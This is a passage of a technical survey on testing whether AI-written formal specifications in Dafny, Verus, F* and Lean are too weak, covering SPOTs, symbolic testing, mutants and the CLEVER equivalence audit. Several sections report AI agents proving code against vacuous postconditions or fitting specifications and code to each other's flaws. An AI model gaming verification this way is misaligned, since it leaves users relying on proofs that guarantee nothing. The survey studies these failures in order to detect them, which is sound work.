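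| [0, 0, 0] | 0–1 and 0–2 | 4 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [0, 2, 0] | 1–2 and 0–2 | 5 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [0, 2, 1] | 1–2 only, so vertex 0 is cut off | Not a spanning tree | Accepts | Rejects |

AutoCLRS did contain a lemma, `prim_result_is_mst`, that was meant to let a caller conclude from `prim_correct` that the output was a minimum spanning tree, but its precondition was too strong to be useful. A reader who searched the project for a theorem about minimum spanning trees would have found this lemma, with a proof the verifier had accepted. The test revealed more because it had to apply the lemma to a real output, which meant proving the precondition first.

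The agents needed several rounds to strengthen the postcondition and complete the proof that the code satisfied it. The revised test uses the same triangle and proves that the output tree contains only the edges 0–1 and 1–2, with a total weight of 3.

If all three edges in this test's graph had weight 1, each of the three trees would be a correct answer with a total weight of 2. A correct specification would accept all three, so a test that asserted the edges 0–1 and 1–2 would fail. The test should instead assert only that the result is a spanning tree of weight 2. More generally, when a requirement allows several results, the author of a SPOT should either choose an input with a single correct answer or assert a property instead of an exact result.

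### What a passing test can miss

In the study, the specifications of the other 44 algorithms were judged precise enough. Swamy and Lahiri reviewed the tests for these and found them useful, but wrote that it would be hasty to treat the judgement as accurate, because small tests might not cover every part of a specification. They report no independent count of the gaps that the tests missed, so the number of algorithms with gaps could be higher than the eight this method found.

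If the earlier sorting postcondition, which ignores how often each element occurs, also fixes the length of the result, a SPOT on [3, 1, 2] passes but one on [2, 1, 2] fails. Each proof is conclusive for its own input but provides no evidence about other inputs.

Test inputs, like witnesses for a precondition, should include unusual cases, such as repeated elements, empty lists and full tables. The expected results should come from the requirement, because an author who starts from the specification will tend to test what it already covers.

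The tests also need review. An agent can misread the requirement and write a test with the wrong expected answer, or leave a loophole like the `if` in the hash table test. Swamy and Lahiri argue that tests can be easier to review than specifications because tests are small and concrete. A reviewer needs training in logic to judge a definition of a permutation, but not to check that [3, 1, 2] should become [1, 2, 3].

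Agents that write both the specification and the tests could also tailor one to the other. A specification of insertion sort that described only three-element lists would pass the test above but be useless for longer lists. Swamy and Lahiri had not seen this happen. The gaps they found were in specifications that were too weak in general, not ones that covered only the tested cases. They suggest having separate agents write the tests and hiding those tests from the agents that write the specifications and proofs.

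A SPOT also does not show whether a specification is well written. Swamy and Lahiri consider good specifications to be abstract and concise, and they found many of the agents' proofs of SPOTs verbose. They suggest that the amount of help a SPOT's proof needs might be a rough measure of the specification's quality, because clean specifications usually lead to shorter proofs.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the tests. The repairs followed several more rounds in which Swamy and Lahiri criticised the specifications in ordinary language, and the study had no comparison group in which agents received the same criticism without SPOTs. The hash table and Prim's algorithm show that the tests can find serious gaps, but the study did not measure how many of the eight another careful review would have caught.

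### Using the tests earlier and in other languages

A SPOT needs a specification but no code, so a team can write SPOTs before implementing anything. Swamy and Lahiri propose settling a library's interfaces first and sketching SPOTs for them, to expose weak postconditions before agents spend weeks proving code against them. Because a specification finalized too early may turn out to be impossible to prove, they recommend writing tests early, then attempting proofs, and revising both.

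The group behind F* has since made the method part of its general advice. F*'s *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits* lists SPOTs among the ways to check that an agent's work matches what the user intended. It gives the example of asking whether the definition of a list-reversing function allows a proof that reversing [1, 2, 3] gives [3, 2, 1]. AutoCLRS now belongs to a larger collection, whose front page, FStarLang's *AlgoStar*, directs readers to a review file for each algorithm that records what the agents proved and the known gaps.

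Textbook algorithms are convenient subjects because anyone can work out the right answer for a small input. F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* reports that agents have since written a verified garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory, and a verified implementation of TLS 1.3, a protocol for secure internet connections. Each is more than 100,000 lines long. A three-element example that tests the specification's main guarantee is harder to find for programs like these, and the AutoCLRS results do not show how well SPOTs would work on them.

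The effort SPOTs require depends heavily on the verifier. They suit Dafny, Verus and F*, whose automatic solvers can often prove a small test in milliseconds. When Sergey and colleagues tried them in Lean, many of the assertions fell just outside what automatic methods could prove, so each test needed a hand-written proof or a compute-intensive search by an AI system. A budget that would cover dozens of SPOTs in Dafny barely covered three or four in Lean.

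Lahiri and other researchers have since applied a related idea to Java on a much larger scale. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 specifications that a Java verifier had accepted, most of them written by language models, and found that 22.7% had no postcondition. The researchers then gave the verifier concrete inputs and outputs with a small stub that omitted the function's body. As in a SPOT, this meant the code could not make up for a weak specification. Only 35.6% of the accepted specifications both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs. This is far worse than the AutoCLRS result, but the two figures measure different things. The Java specifications also came from automated runs, some with fairly old models, without the month of human criticism that the AutoCLRS specifications received.

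The Java study is also somewhat reassuring about the risk of fitting specifications too closely to tests. When three coding agents received this kind of feedback while they worked, all of them produced adequate specifications for more tasks, and the researchers measured this improvement on tests the agents had never seen.

A newer check removes the need to work out an expected result. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a probe that calls a function twice and asks the verifier to prove from the specification that the two results are equal. In Dafny, such a probe for sorting would be:

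```
method ProbeSort(a: seq<int>)
{
  var r1 := Sort(a);
  var r2 := Sort(a);
  assert r1 == r2;
}
```

If the postcondition requires only that the result be in order, the first call might return [1, 1, 1] and the second [3, 3, 3], so the proof that the results are equal fails. The full specification of sorting requires the two results to be equal, although Dafny would need a lemma to prove it. The probe covers every permitted input at once, including the lists with repeated elements that a SPOT on [3, 1, 2] misses.

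But two equal results can both be wrong. The earlier version of `Largest` with the postcondition `m == Max(a)` would pass the probe but fail a SPOT that asserts a result of −3 for [−5, −3, −7].

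## Testing whether the specification rejects wrong results

A reviewer can also test a specification without using the code, by checking whether it accepts individual results known to be right and rejects others known to be wrong. Unlike a SPOT, this test needs no adjustment when an input has several right answers. The share of wrong results that the specification accepts roughly measures its weakness.

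A specification is sound if it accepts every correct result and complete if it rejects every incorrect one. (Several papers, including that of Wang and colleagues, use the two words the other way round, so readers should check which definition a published score uses.) Nobody can try every result, so the test uses two finite sets of input-output pairs. In T⁺, each y is a correct result for its input x, and in T⁻, each y is a wrong one. The specification passes if it meets both conditions:

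**Soundness: for every (x, y) in T⁺, P(x) implies Q(x, y).**

**Completeness: for every (x, y) in T⁻, P(x) is true and Q(x, y) is false.**

The second condition includes P(x) because a specification accepts every result for an input that its precondition excludes. Tests of the postcondition alone miss this. *Beyond Type-checking* reports a constructed case in which a specification scores perfectly on postcondition tests even though its precondition excludes every input the user needs.

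For `Largest` and the list [5, 3, 7], the correct result is 7. The table tries five postconditions on it and on four wrong results:

| Postcondition | 7 (correct) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | Wrong results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m is at least 0 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | 0 of 4 |
| No element exceeds m | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | 3 of 4 |
| m occurs in the list | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | 2 of 4 |
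| m occurs in the list and no element exceeds it | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | 4 of 4 |
| m occurs in the list and every element is smaller than m | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | 4 of 4 |

The postcondition in the second row is weak, but only the result 8 shows it. A reviewer who had tried just 3 and 5 would have given it a perfect score. The postcondition in the last row has `<` where it should have `<=`, so it accepts nothing. It therefore passes the completeness test, and only the soundness test catches the mistake.

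### Letting the verifier decide

In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), Lahiri introduced a way to decide both conditions in Dafny without running anything, called symbolic testing. The tester keeps the specification, throws away the body of the method, and puts one input and one result in its place:

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
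  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
{
  assume {:axiom} a == [5, 3, 7];
  m := 7;
}
```

The `assume` statement is legitimate here because it only selects the input to test. Dafny verifies this method, so the postcondition accepts 7. If the tester changes the last line to `m := 5`, verification correctly fails. With `m := 8` it succeeds, so the specification accepts a wrong result.

Lahiri applied the method to 153 Dafny specifications, most of them written by GPT-4. Other researchers had already labelled these by hand as wrong, weak or strong. Each task came with three tests, and a short script produced up to five wrong results per test by making small changes to the correct result. A specification's completeness score was the share of these wrong results that it rejected.

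The script could handle only 64 of the 153 specifications. Among those 64, with a few exceptions, specifications labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. Lahiri gives no overall rate of agreement between scores and labels.

In at least three of the exceptions, people had overrated the specification. One task was to find the elements that two lists share. The specification required every element of the result to occur in both lists and none to appear twice. For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the right answer is [4, 5], but Dafny also accepted [4] and [5], because the specification didn't require the result to contain all the shared elements. People had labelled this specification strong, and it scored 0.6.

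In three other cases, a specification labelled strong failed the soundness test because the test itself was wrong. One test, for instance, gave the cube of 5 as 25 because of a copying error. A failed soundness test therefore shows only that the specification and the example disagree.

Lahiri tries wrong results only after Dafny has proved that the specification accepts the right ones. This is meant to reduce the risk that a verification fails only because Dafny missed a proof that exists. The two proofs differ in a single value and probably need the same reasoning, so it is a plausible conjecture that if the second fails, it is most likely because the result violates the postcondition.

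An appendix to the paper considers proving instead that the expected result is the only one allowed, which is what a SPOT does. Lahiri rejected this as a way to score specifications because it gives no credit to a specification that is strong but imprecise, and because it fails a correct specification that allows more than one result, such as one that lets the shared elements come in either order.

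### Running the postcondition as a program

The other way to test a result is to turn the postcondition into a program. Xie and colleagues built a tool called Post2Exe that translates Verus postconditions into ordinary Rust functions. A "for all" over a limited range becomes a loop. For the weak postcondition of `Largest`, the translation would look roughly like this:

```
fn accepts(a: &[i64], m: i64) -> bool {
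    for k in 0..a.len() {
        if a[k] > m { return false; }
    }
    true
}
```

For the list [5, 3, 7], the function returns true for 7, false for 5 and true for 8. It needs no solver, so a tester can try thousands of results quickly, and it always returns true or false unless it runs out of time.

Xie and colleagues first used Post2Exe to check their own benchmark, VeriContest, which consists of 1,006 programming-contest problems with specifications, code and proofs. A typical problem has about 270 correct input-output pairs and 2,600 wrong ones. Experts had already reviewed the specifications, and Verus had verified a working solution against each. Post2Exe could translate 854 of the postconditions, and 60 of those (7.0%) accepted at least one wrong result. One was for a task that requires finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or returning −1 for both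 if the number is absent. The postcondition accepted [−9, −8] because it did not exclude other negative numbers.

Reviewers read the 152 postconditions that Post2Exe could not translate and found 13 more (8.6%) that were incomplete. This rate is similar to the rate from testing, but the untranslatable postconditions tend to belong to harder problems, so the comparison does not establish that reading works as well as testing. The results still show that one round of expert review misses errors.

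The researchers then asked ten language models to write specifications from the problem descriptions, with one attempt each. GPT-5.5 did best with 57.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 27.2%. Both models wrote correct code for more than 95% of the problems.

Syntax errors, which a verifier would have reported at once, caused 72% of GPT-5.5's failures and almost half of Claude's, so these scores do not mean that the models usually write weak specifications. The dangerous failures are specifications that parse but have the wrong content. The postcondition alone was wrong in about 20% of all problems for Claude and about 3% for GPT-5.5. Some of these postconditions will have been too strict rather than too weak.

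When the models had to write the specification, code and proof together, Claude wrote a correct binary search for the first-and-last-position problem but proved it against the postcondition `result.len() == 2`, which any list of two numbers satisfies. The program passed every test of its output, so only the tests of the specification exposed the fault.

### Cases written to break programs

The wrong results matter as much as the method of trying them. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, took theirs from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. After a program has passed the official tests there, other contestants can try to "hack" it by submitting an input meant to make it fail. Each hack gives the researchers a test:

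1. If Codeforces rejects the input as invalid, the precondition should reject it too.
2. If the input is valid, the precondition should accept it.
3. If the hacked program then gives a wrong answer, the postcondition should reject that answer.
4. If the program gives a right answer after all, the postcondition should accept it.

The official tests supply more valid inputs and right answers. On average, each of the benchmark's 581 problems has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid ones, 78 right answers and 55 wrong ones. The evaluator combines the two methods described above. It first tries to prove with Verus that the specification accepts or rejects a case, and if neither proof succeeds, it compiles and runs the specification.

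An AI agent working on a problem could consult the documentation, run Verus and try three sample cases, none of which the specification had to reject. It had 75 minutes and a budget of $2.50. The specification then had to give the right verdict on every hidden case:

| Model | Accepted everything it should | Also rejected everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
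| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Three open-weight models | 24.8–31.8% | 21.5–25.5% |

GPT-5.3-Codex's score is almost 19 percentage points lower in the second column than in the first. A benchmark that tested only right answers would have passed the specifications that account for this difference. Some of them would still reject wrong programs, because the second column also counts a specification as a failure if its precondition admits invalid inputs, which does not weaken the guarantee for valid ones.

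Some specifications would certainly accept a wrong result. One problem asks the program to divide a range of whole numbers into pairs with no common factor. GPT-5.3-Codex's postcondition required only that the two numbers in a pair not both be even, a mistake that two hacks exposed. For the numbers from 3 to 6, it accepted the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6), although 3 and 6 are both divisible by 3.

GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve problems for which it had written a faulty specification. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 such problems where each input had a single right answer, and the model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them (81.8%). Its specifications also varied between attempts. In three attempts at the whole benchmark, it succeeded at least once on 75.6% of the problems but all three times on only 34.8%.

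The researchers also had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications by reading them. The model approved 49 (25.7%) of the 191 that compiled but failed a test, and objected to 26 of the 336 that passed every test. Some of those objections may have been right, because the tests could have missed a fault. *AuXSpec* (2026) makes a model's objections easier to check by instructing the reviewing model to name a concrete value that the specification wrongly accepts or a correct output that it rejects. A program can often confirm how the specification treats that value, but this doesn't catch faults that the model overlooks.

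These scores date from the first half of 2026 and probably understate what current models can do. GPT-5.5 had scored about 14% on VeriContest's proof-writing task. In October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved the solutions to every problem correct in Lean, with many attempts allowed. They gave the model the specifications, so the result doesn't show whether models have improved as much at writing them.

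### Where the wrong results come from

Some systems never test specifications against wrong results. In *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis*, Suresh, Korczynski and Vanegue (2026) generate specifications for existing C++ libraries and test them by fuzzing (running the code on large numbers of automatically generated inputs). If a run violates the specification, the system discards the specification and tries again. This tests soundness thoroughly if the code is correct, but a specification that is always true also passes. Depending on the model and library, between 6% and 17% of the specifications that passed were simply `true`.

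The paper's introduction to specifications contains the same mistake as the faulty `Abs`. It encodes "if p then q₁, else q₂" as "(p implies q₁) or (not p implies q₂)", a condition that no run could violate.

The easiest way to produce wrong results is to alter correct ones. Xie and colleagues alter a number by adding or subtracting a little, changing its sign or doubling it, and a list by swapping, dropping or reversing elements. But an altered result may still be correct. If a task allows the shared elements of two lists to be returned in any order, reversing [4, 5] gives another correct answer, and a good specification scores lower for accepting it.

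*Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) shuffles the correct results among the inputs, so that one input gets the result for another. Every shuffled result has a plausible format, but it may happen to be correct for its new input. A specification therefore passes if it rejects more than half of the shuffled results. This threshold is lenient, because a specification can accept almost half of the results and still pass, even if all of them are wrong.

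Altered programs, known as mutants, produce more realistic errors. A mutant of `Largest` that has `<` in place of `>` returns 3 for [5, 3, 7], and one whose loop stops a step early returns 5. Xie and colleagues use a tool to make small changes like these, and also ask a language model for five subtly broken versions of each solution. They keep a broken version only if it passes some tests and fails others.

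But realistic errors can all be of one type. Both mutants of `Largest` return an element of the list, so neither shows that "no element exceeds m" is too weak. A mutant that starts from `m := 0` would show this, but only on a list of negative numbers such as [−5, −3, −7], where it returns 0. Hacks have an advantage because the wrong answers come from programs good enough to pass the official tests, but few tasks outside programming contests have hacks.

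### Verifying a mutant against the original specification

Mutants can also be used to test a specification without a list of right answers. The tester changes the code, leaves the specification alone and runs the verifier on the resulting mutant. If the mutant verifies, the specification may be too weak to distinguish it from the original program. *MutDafny* (2025) does this for Dafny with 40 kinds of change. It produced 118,458 mutants of 794 programs, and examining a sample of the mutants that verified revealed five weak specifications.

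Most of the work is examining the surviving mutants, because many changes do not affect what a program returns. In `Largest`, for example, replacing `>` with `>=` only makes the program overwrite `m` with an equal number. Conversely, a mutant may fail to verify because the loop invariants no longer suit the altered code, even though its results satisfy the specification.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) settles the first difficulty by running both the original program and the mutant. If the mutant verifies and returns something different from the original on a permitted input, the specification provably allows two different results for that input. One example program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high, but its postcondition requires only that the number not be negative. A mutant that always returns 0 therefore verifies, even though the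 original returns 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

To show that a specification allows only one result, they have Dafny prove that two calls with the same input give the same result, much like the probe in *SpecAgent*. The two procedures automatically settled 91.3% of 3,910 methods from two existing collections, and the researchers supplied evidence for the rest. By this standard, 16.3% of the collections' original labels were wrong. In one collection, among files containing a single method, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong allowed more than one result. In the other, which people had labelled by hand, 19 of the 20 wrong labels also called a specification strong when it allowed more than one result.

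Silva and colleagues call a specification weak if it allows two results for the same input. That includes specifications that leave a choice open on purpose, such as the order of the shared elements, so their figures overstate how many are faulty. Somebody still has to decide whether the user would accept both results, which is easier than reading the specification, at least when the results differ as clearly as 462 and 0.

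### Specifications that cannot be run

A program can use a loop to check a condition for every position in a list, but a loop over every whole number would never end. Other conditions have a finite range that is still far too large to loop over. If a task asks for the smallest set of items that meets some target, checking the postcondition means comparing the result with every other set, and 40 items have more than a trillion subsets.

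Conditions like these are common in difficult problems, which often ask for the best of many possible answers. The test is therefore least available for the problems where a reader is most likely to need help. Post2Exe could not translate 5% of the postconditions for LeetCode's easy problems, 12% for its medium ones, 18% for its hard ones, and 41% for the harder Codeforces problems.

Serbanuta and colleagues met the same limit when they translated VeriContest's specifications for their own verifier and ran the translations on the benchmark's test cases. They could check 658 of the 1,007 specifications. Another 134 contained a quantifier (a "for all" or "there exists") whose values the test could not enumerate, and for 169 more the tests did not finish. Most of the remaining 46 had no test cases.

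Ghost variables, such as the counter `steps` in the specification of insertion sort, are a different obstacle because the finished program has no values for them. Conditions on memory are easier to handle. Suresh and colleagues check at run time that two data structures don't overlap by recording the memory addresses each one uses.

Symbolic testing can handle some specifications that cannot be run, since a verifier can reason about all whole numbers at once. But it has trouble with conditions that a program could easily check. To confirm that 97 is prime, the solver has to check every possible divisor up to 96, and it may not do so without hints. Functions that call themselves cause similar trouble because Dafny normally expands them only a few times. That is enough for many general proofs, but counting the true values in a list of ten takes about ten expansions. These difficulties, along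 with limitations of the script, explain why Lahiri could test fewer than half of the 153 specifications.

A specification's author can sometimes avoid this difficulty by writing conditions that a program can run. Agarwal and colleagues extended the evaluator to compile sets, tables and "for all" statements about several variables, then told their agents which constructs it could compile. For at least 86% of the problems, at least one model wrote a specification that compiled and passed every test.

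### Faults outside the test set

A specification that rejects 2,600 wrong results may still accept another. Wang and colleagues measured how often such tests miss faults by comparing AI-written Verus specifications with reference specifications. Input-output tests rejected 23.6% of the programs that Verus had accepted. Of those that passed, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference, so passing the tests left considerable doubt. The other 36.8% are not all faulty, because a proof can fail for lack of a hint and a reference can itself be wrong.

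In one of their examples, the program must return the shortest list in a collection. The AI-written postcondition requires the result to be as short as the shortest list but does not require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it accepts [9]. A test that tried only [1, 2] as a wrong result would miss this flaw, because the postcondition correctly rejects that list.

Adding more test cases of the same type catches fewer and fewer additional faulty specifications. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how many faulty specifications smaller test sets would have caught, and found that the first few dozen cases of each type caught nearly all of them. Smaller sets can therefore save time, but the calculation covers only faults that the full set can detect, so it doesn't estimate how many the full set misses.

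It is more efficient to choose wrong results that each break exactly one condition of the requirement. For `Largest` and [5, 3, 7], the result 5 occurs in the list but is too small, and 8 is large enough but does not occur in the list. For sorting [2, 1, 2], the result [2, 1, 2] has the right elements in the wrong order, and [1, 1, 2] is in order but has the wrong elements. If the specification leaves out a condition, the result that breaks only that condition will pass, and the reviewer will see which one is missing. This method cannot reveal a condition that the reviewer has also forgotten.

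## Comparing with a second specification

A reviewer who has forgotten a condition may still find it in a specification that somebody else wrote from the same requirement. The check is to prove that the two specifications are equivalent. With preconditions P₁ and P₂ and postconditions Q₁ and Q₂, the claim is:

**For every x, P₁(x) holds if and only if P₂(x) holds, and for every x that meets them and every y, Q₁(x, y) holds if and only if Q₂(x, y) holds.**

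Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, print two specifications of one task, which makes a convenient example. The function takes a list q and a number w. It should return true exactly when the list reads the same in both directions and its sum is at most w. In Dafny, with `Palindrome` and `Sum` defined elsewhere, the two postconditions are:

```
predicate Short(q: seq<int>, w: int, r: bool)
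{ r <==> (Palindrome(q) && Sum(q) <= w) }

predicate Long(q: seq<int>, w: int, r: bool)
{ (r ==> Palindrome(q)) && (r ==> Sum(q) <= w) &&
  (!Palindrome(q) ==> !r) && (Sum(q) > w ==> !r) }

lemma SameResults(q: seq<int>, w: int, r: bool)
  ensures Short(q, w, r) <==> Long(q, w, r)
{ }
```

`Long` is weaker than `Short`, although it looks more thorough. Its last two conditions only restate the first two, and none of the four requires the result to be true. For q = [3] and w = 5, the right result is true, but `Long` also accepts false, so Dafny rejects the lemma. If the reviewer replaces `<==>` in the lemma with `==>`, Dafny accepts it, because every result that satisfies `Short` also satisfies `Long`.

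Thakur and colleagues preferred the style of `Long` because an AI system can copy `Short` straight into the program. They spent about 25 minutes writing each of CLEVER's specifications and another 15 reviewing it. They described the specifications as complete, but a program that always returns false satisfies the one for this task.

A successful proof shows that the two specifications are equivalent, but both may still be wrong. Two vacuous specifications are equivalent, and so are two that contain the same misreading of the requirement. Agreement is therefore good evidence only if the second author worked from the requirement without seeing the first specification or the code.

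### The CLEVER audit

CLEVER scores AI systems with this check. A system reads a task in ordinary language, writes a specification, and must prove it equivalent to a reference specification that it did not see while writing its own. It must also write code and prove that the code meets the reference specification. In 2025, no system that Thakur and colleagues tested completed all of these steps for more than one of the 161 tasks.

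Sosso and colleagues ran the benchmark again in 2026 with three coding agents, each built on a different model: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the freely downloadable Kimi K2.5. An agent that could not prove equivalence could report that it had simply failed, that one of the specifications contradicted the task, or that both were defensible readings of it. It had to support the last two verdicts with an argument or a counterexample. Claude's first run ended as follows:

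| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude proved the specifications equivalent | 59 |
| Claude found the reference faulty | 66 |
| Claude found its own specification faulty | 9 |
| Claude found both faulty | 1 |
| Claude judged both to be defensible readings | 22 |
| Claude ran out of time | 4 |

Under CLEVER's rules, Claude failed on 102 tasks, but by its own account it had written a faulty specification for only ten. An AI system is hardly a neutral judge of whether its own work or somebody else's is wrong, so the researchers checked Claude's arguments themselves. After two further runs with different instructions, they combined the verdicts:

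| Combined verdict | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference specification is faulty | 80 |
| A definition that the specifications rely on is faulty | 1 |
| Claude proved at least one specification equivalent to a sound reference | 65 |
| The reference is sound, but Claude's specifications followed other defensible readings | 13 |
| Claude produced no valid specification | 2 |

GPT-5.4 and Kimi, which did not contribute to these verdicts, between them flagged the reference as faulty on 77 of the 81 tasks in the first two rows and on eight of the other 80. The CLEVER team then reviewed every reported fault and every ambiguous task, and accepted all the findings.

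Half of the human-written references in a carefully reviewed benchmark were therefore faulty. When two specifications disagree, the older one may be wrong.

### Errors by people and errors by Claude

The table groups the faults in the 80 references. The counts add up to 85 because five specifications contain two types of error.

| Type of error | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | 21 | The task needs the largest prime number in a list, but the specification selects the smallest |
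| "And" in place of "if … then", or the reverse | 15 | For 2ⁿ modulo p, the program must make p positive, which is impossible when the input p is 0 |
| Missing parentheses | 12 | The task is to remove the vowels from a text, but an empty result always passes |
| Missing constraint or special case | 12 | The task concerns sums of positive even numbers, but the specification allows zeros |
| Lean's rules for numbers, types and list positions | 11 | A subtraction that should give a negative number gives 0 |
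| "For all" with too wide a range | 7 | The result must be the smallest path even when compared with paths of the wrong length |
| A condition that is always true | 5 | The task is to list the distinct elements, but an empty list passes |
| Too strict | 2 | An area must be more exact than rounding to two decimals allows |

Mistakes in expressing an idea in Lean affected 48 of the 80. Of Claude's ten faulty specifications in the first run, only one contained such a mistake. Five lacked a constraint, two stated the wrong relation between input and result, and two were too strict. Written advice about when to impose constraints reduced Claude's faulty specifications from ten to two. When the researchers asked for several different readings of each task, missing constraints again became Claude's most common error.

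These different habits probably explain why the comparison was so productive. The people and the AI system seldom made the same mistake on the same task.

### What proving the code revealed

The agents also wrote code for each reference specification and tried to prove it correct. This let Sosso and colleagues measure how many of the 81 faulty entries come to light when somebody simply verifies a program:

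| | Claude | GPT-5.4 | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt exposed the fault | 44 | 41 | 39 |
| The agent proved code correct anyway | 34 | 33 | 24 |
| … among 17 entries where the fault probably weakened the specification | 13 | 13 | 8 |
| … among the other 64 entries | 21 | 20 | 16 |

Verification exposed only about half of the faults. It was least useful for weakened specifications, the faults that matter most to somebody relying on a proof. Claude certified code for 76% of the weakened specifications, compared with 33% of the others.

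The agents could also read the specification while writing the code, so they could write a program to fit a mistake in it. One reference specification for an encryption task reverses the direction of the shift, so a program that decrypts would meet it.

### When both specifications contain the mistake

Across all runs, Lean accepted 311 equivalence proofs, seven of them for faulty entries. In three of the seven, the agent had made the same mistake as the human author. One task is to find the two closest numbers in a list, which for [1, 4, 4] are 4 and 4. The reference compared only distinct values and so missed pairs of equal numbers, as did Kimi's specification. In another of the three, GPT-5.4 repeated the reference's error in a task about upper-case and lower-case keys, where digits passed the tests for both upper and lower case. It found the error on its next run, when the researchers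 also supplied test cases.

Two more of the seven proofs relied on the faulty definition that CLEVER supplies for one task. Both specifications used that definition, so comparing them could not reveal the fault. A second author should write their own definitions as well as their own postcondition. The last two proofs were vacuous, for a reason explained below.

Seven in 311 is a low rate, but it comes from comparing AI-written specifications with human-written ones. Two AI systems that both tend to leave out constraints may agree on a faulty specification more often. The audit did not compare the agents' specifications with one another.

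Memorisation is another threat to independence. CLEVER had been public since February 2025, so the models may have seen the references in training, and a specification recalled from memory can't confirm that the reference is correct. Sosso and colleagues point out that recall would have made the models reproduce the faults rather than report them. They also tested GPT-5.1, whose training data ends before CLEVER's release, on 16 randomly chosen tasks. It flagged the reference as faulty in seven of the nine tasks where it was, and in none of the other seven.

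### Equivalent because no program can satisfy either

CLEVER does not compare specifications one result at a time. Write S₁(f, x) if the program f satisfies one specification on the input x, and S₂(f, x) if it satisfies the other. The theorem that a system has to prove is:

**For all f: (for all x, S₁(f, x)) if and only if (for all x, S₂(f, x)).**

In other words, the same programs satisfy both specifications. The trouble starts when no program satisfies either. Suppose that S₁ is the specification of `Largest` without its precondition, and S₂ is the corresponding specification of the smallest element:

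| Input | Results that S₁ accepts | Results that S₂ accepts |
|---|---|---|
| [5, 3, 7] | 7 | 3 |
| [] | None | None |

Any program f returns some number for the empty list, and that number is not in the list, so f fails both S₁ and S₂ on this input. "For all x, S₁(f, x)" and "for all x, S₂(f, x)" are therefore both false, which makes them equivalent. This is true of every f, so the theorem holds. Lean would accept its proof even though S₁ is meant to describe the largest element and S₂ the smallest.

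Claude proved two such theorems during the audit. One concerned a task in which the program reads quantities of fruit from a sentence. The reference had no precondition excluding sentences in the wrong format, and no result could satisfy the reference for those sentences.

Sosso and colleagues suggest two remedies. The simplest is to compare the specifications at each input:

**For all f and all x: S₁(f, x) if and only if S₂(f, x).**

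A program that returns 7 for [5, 3, 7] satisfies S₁ there and fails S₂, so the false equivalence is no longer provable.

This pointwise statement can be too strict if a specification refers to the program's results on other inputs. For example, one specification might require f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1, and f(n) = f(n − 1) + f(n − 2) for n ≥ 2, while another requires f(n) to be the nth Fibonacci number. Exactly the same programs satisfy both. But a program that always returns 0 meets the first specification's requirement at n = 2, since 0 = 0 + 0, and fails the second's, which is f(2) = 1, so the pointwise equivalence is false.

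The other remedy is to keep CLEVER's theorem and add a witness, a program that provably satisfies one of the specifications on every input. The theorem implies that the witness also satisfies the other specification. The two specifications in the table have no witness, because no program can satisfy either of them on the empty list.

If each specification checks each result only against the input that produced it, the theorem and a witness together imply the pointwise statement. Suppose S₁ accepts a result y for some input x. If we change the witness to return y for x and leave its other results alone, it still satisfies S₁. By the theorem it also satisfies S₂, so S₂ accepts y for x. The same argument works with S₁ and S₂ swapped.

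### The code as the second specification

A second specification takes effort to write, and Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, avoid that effort by comparing the specification with the code. Ordinary verification shows that the code's result satisfies the specification. They add the converse, that any result satisfying the specification equals the code's result. Their example is a function `Max` for two numbers whose postcondition requires only that the result be at least a. Slightly adapted, the added check is:

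```
method CheckMax(a: int, b: int)
{
  var m: int := *;
  assume {:axiom} m >= a;
  var v := Max(a, b);
  assert v == m;
}
```

The `*` lets `m` be any number, and the `assume` line restricts it to numbers that the postcondition allows. For a = 3 and b = 5, `m` could be 3 or 100, so Dafny rejects the assertion. Dafny ignores the body of `Max` when checking a call, so the comparison in effect tests whether the specification allows two different results. Like the probe that calls a function twice, it rejects a good specification that deliberately leaves a choice open.

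Zeng and colleagues applied the check to three older Dafny collections. It passed 76.2% of DafnySynthesis, 61.3% of CloverBench and 43.1% of DafnyBench, which was not designed to have complete specifications. Not all of the rest are weak. For example, one fault the researchers report is that the specification of a method for swapping the first and last elements of an array does not state that the array's length stays the same. Arrays in Dafny cannot change length, so this omission does not allow any incorrect program to pass.

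Comparing a specification with the code is a poor way to check that it captures the requirement, because the same system usually wrote both. The preprint *VeriEquivBench* (2025) includes a task to count the ways to arrange players in a tournament bracket. The AI-written program returns 2ⁿ⁻¹ for n players, and its postcondition requires exactly that number. But 2ⁿ⁻¹ is the number of possible outcomes of n − 1 matches, not the number of ways to arrange the players. The code therefore satisfies the specification, though both are wrong. The program also passed 85% of the AI-written unit tests for the task.

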